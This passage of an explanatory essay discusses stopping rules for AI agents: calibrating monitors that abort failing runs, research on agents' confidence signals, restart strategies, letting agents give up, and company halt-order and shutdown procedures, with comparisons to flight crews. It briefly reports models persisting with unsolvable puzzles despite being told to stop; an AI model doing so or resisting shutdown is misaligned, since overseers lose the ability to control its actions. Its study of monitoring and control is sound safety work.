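A high target also takes many runs to verify. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle's safe flights, 299 good runs without a false abort are needed to be 95 per cent confident that the monitor lets at least 99 per cent of good runs finish (0.99^299 is about 5 per cent). If the monitor stops one good run in the test, the number needed rises to about 470. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would need about 900 runs to produce 299 good ones. The 90 runs behind the StopLoss threshold could not have supported a guarantee above about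 97 per cent at that confidence, even if the threshold had stopped none of them.

A proof of this kind also applies only to tasks like those in the test. On different tasks the figure can be far off, as with StopLoss's 28 per cent.

### Whether halfway is too early

Ruan's team found that failure was often predictable from the first round, but Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, 2026) found it hard to predict even halfway through. They had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, with up to 80 searches and page visits per question. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers calculated several measures of the model's certainty about its own words.

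They scored each signal by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen failure as more doubtful than a randomly chosen success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence at the last step scored 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and 90 per cent of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the agents' frequent changes of approach. On the hardest set of web searches, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average number of changes was 8.5. An agent's doubts at step 10 may concern a line of search that it drops at step 12. Dropping it is the opposite of plan continuation, and a rule that stopped agents whenever they became unsure could end the run before they did so.

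One weakness is that the main experiment had the agent rate its confidence that the *next step* would find something relevant, not that it would finish the task. The same pattern appeared when one model was asked about the final answer instead, on two of the three sets of questions.

The two teams may disagree for several reasons. Ruan and colleagues used small models on short tasks, where over a third of runs finished within two rounds, and their probes read activations instead of the agent's stated confidence. Neither team tried the probes on long research tasks. StopLoss's results fall between the two teams' results. Its scores were also only a little better than guessing, at about 0.62 on the Luna runs, but it made few mistakes on Verified because it acted only on the most extreme scores.

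The type of task matters too. When three of the models did coding tasks, their confidence halfway through scored between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes last longer in code because the agent must keep working with the files it has changed, while a wasted web search has no lasting effect.

An outside monitor helped somewhat. A newer model that watched one of the agents for signs such as repeated failed searches scored 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better guide (0.93 against 0.81). Similarly, in a flight crew, the monitoring pilot's view is most useful while the pilot flying is still busy.

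Li and colleagues also compared two ways of responding to an agent's low confidence. One made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence fell below 80. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90, restarted it with a warning that its last answer was probably wrong. For the same number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and all three sets of questions. Waiting until the end is reasonable in web research, where a run that finishes with the wrong answer does no harm beyond the cost of running it, but it would be a poor choice for an agent making payments.

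### Starting again

A stopped run may still contain useful work. Wang and colleagues combined a small monitor with a second attempt. They trained the monitor, which read the task and the agent's last eight steps, partly on how many tests the agent's unfinished code would have passed at each point. When set to stop about 5 per cent of good runs, it reduced the amount of text that four models processed by between 14.6 and 20.4 per cent.

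For the second attempt, they made the monitor much more aggressive, accepting that it would stop about a quarter of the good runs. They then tried two ways of starting again with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6 per cent of the tasks when its runs were not interrupted.

| | Tasks solved | Extra text processed | Good runs that the monitor stopped and the second attempt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from nothing | 66.8% | 18% | 27.5% |
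| Start afresh, with the old code changes on offer | 71.8% | 44% | 8.8% |

The new agent did not see the old one's reasoning, because Wang and colleagues had found that a written summary of the failed attempt led the new agent to repeat the same faulty reasoning. This problem is much like diagnostic momentum. The new agent instead got the unfinished changes, which it could inspect, apply or discard, with a note that nobody had verified them.

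Solving an additional 5.2 per cent of the tasks took 44 per cent more text, so each extra solved task used about as much text as eight ordinary attempts. The cost per solve, which StopLoss aims to reduce, rose by a third. The extra text may still be worthwhile for someone who needs the task done.

Advice during the run worked less well. When a stronger model watched for errors and sent corrections, a weak agent solved 4.2 per cent more of the tasks, but Qwen3.6-27B solved 3.2 per cent fewer.

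### Letting the agent give up

An agent can also end its own run, if the people who set it up accept giving up as a valid result. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) sorts the tasks an agent should decline into three types. An infeasible task lacks something essential from the start. An ambiguous task has requirements that conflict or leave too much open. In a trap, the materials look usable but contain an obstacle that the agent discovers only while working. The agent should then stop and report the obstacle.

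Traps are the closest to plan continuation because the right answer changes partway through. But they cover only tasks that nobody could properly finish. When an agent is failing at a feasible task, abstaining is not obviously the right answer, since another attempt might succeed.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 onwards, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal (September 2026), it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down.

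The draft fills a gap, because an instruction to finish a task usually doesn't cover when to abandon it. But it relies on the model following a written rule. The models that persisted with unsolvable puzzles had been told not to, so the rule would probably also need training or outside enforcement.

### Halt orders

OpenAI's stopping rules operate outside the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that a central system can stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of a halt order. Models train without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online.

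In other cases, somebody still has to decide to give the order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 35 seconds hardly matter next to a delay of up to an hour, in which a fast agent can do a great deal.

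The more useful part of the rule is that the run stops unless someone shows that the alarm is false. The same default applies at a decision height, whereas the *Challenger* engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. The rule covers only dangerous behaviour, though, so it would not stop an agent that was merely wasting money on a hopeless plan.

### Where agents have it easier, and harder

The biggest advantage agents have over flight crews is that software can start a fresh copy of an agent from a saved point, while a crew that goes around has to fly the same aircraft back to the same runway with less fuel. An unnecessary abort therefore does much less harm, as long as the run has not changed anything outside its own workspace. Restarting also lets a company test its stopping limits on hundreds of runs before relying on them, which airlines can do only in a simulator.

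An outside monitor also has no stake in the result, such as getting home on time or saving face. The agent can't persuade it to continue if the program never passes on the agent's objections. Captains ignored clear calls to go around at Mangalore and Roanoke, but a monitor that can end the run doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

Stopping rules are harder to set for agents than for pilots because nobody has agreed on how to measure a failing plan. Airlines disagree about their gates, but they all measure speed, height and descent rate. StopLoss uses the last three actions, the probes use activations, and the agents in the web searches rated their own confidence. Each monitor's threshold has to be recalibrated when the tasks change, and probably when the model changes too. A company that deploys a new agent on unfamiliar tasks will not have 299 successful runs to calibrate the threshold.

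Until an agent can make reliable forecasts, a strict limit on irreversible actions and a generous budget cap are safer than a stopping rule that depends on forecasts. Such a rule makes more sense for work that the agent can easily repeat.
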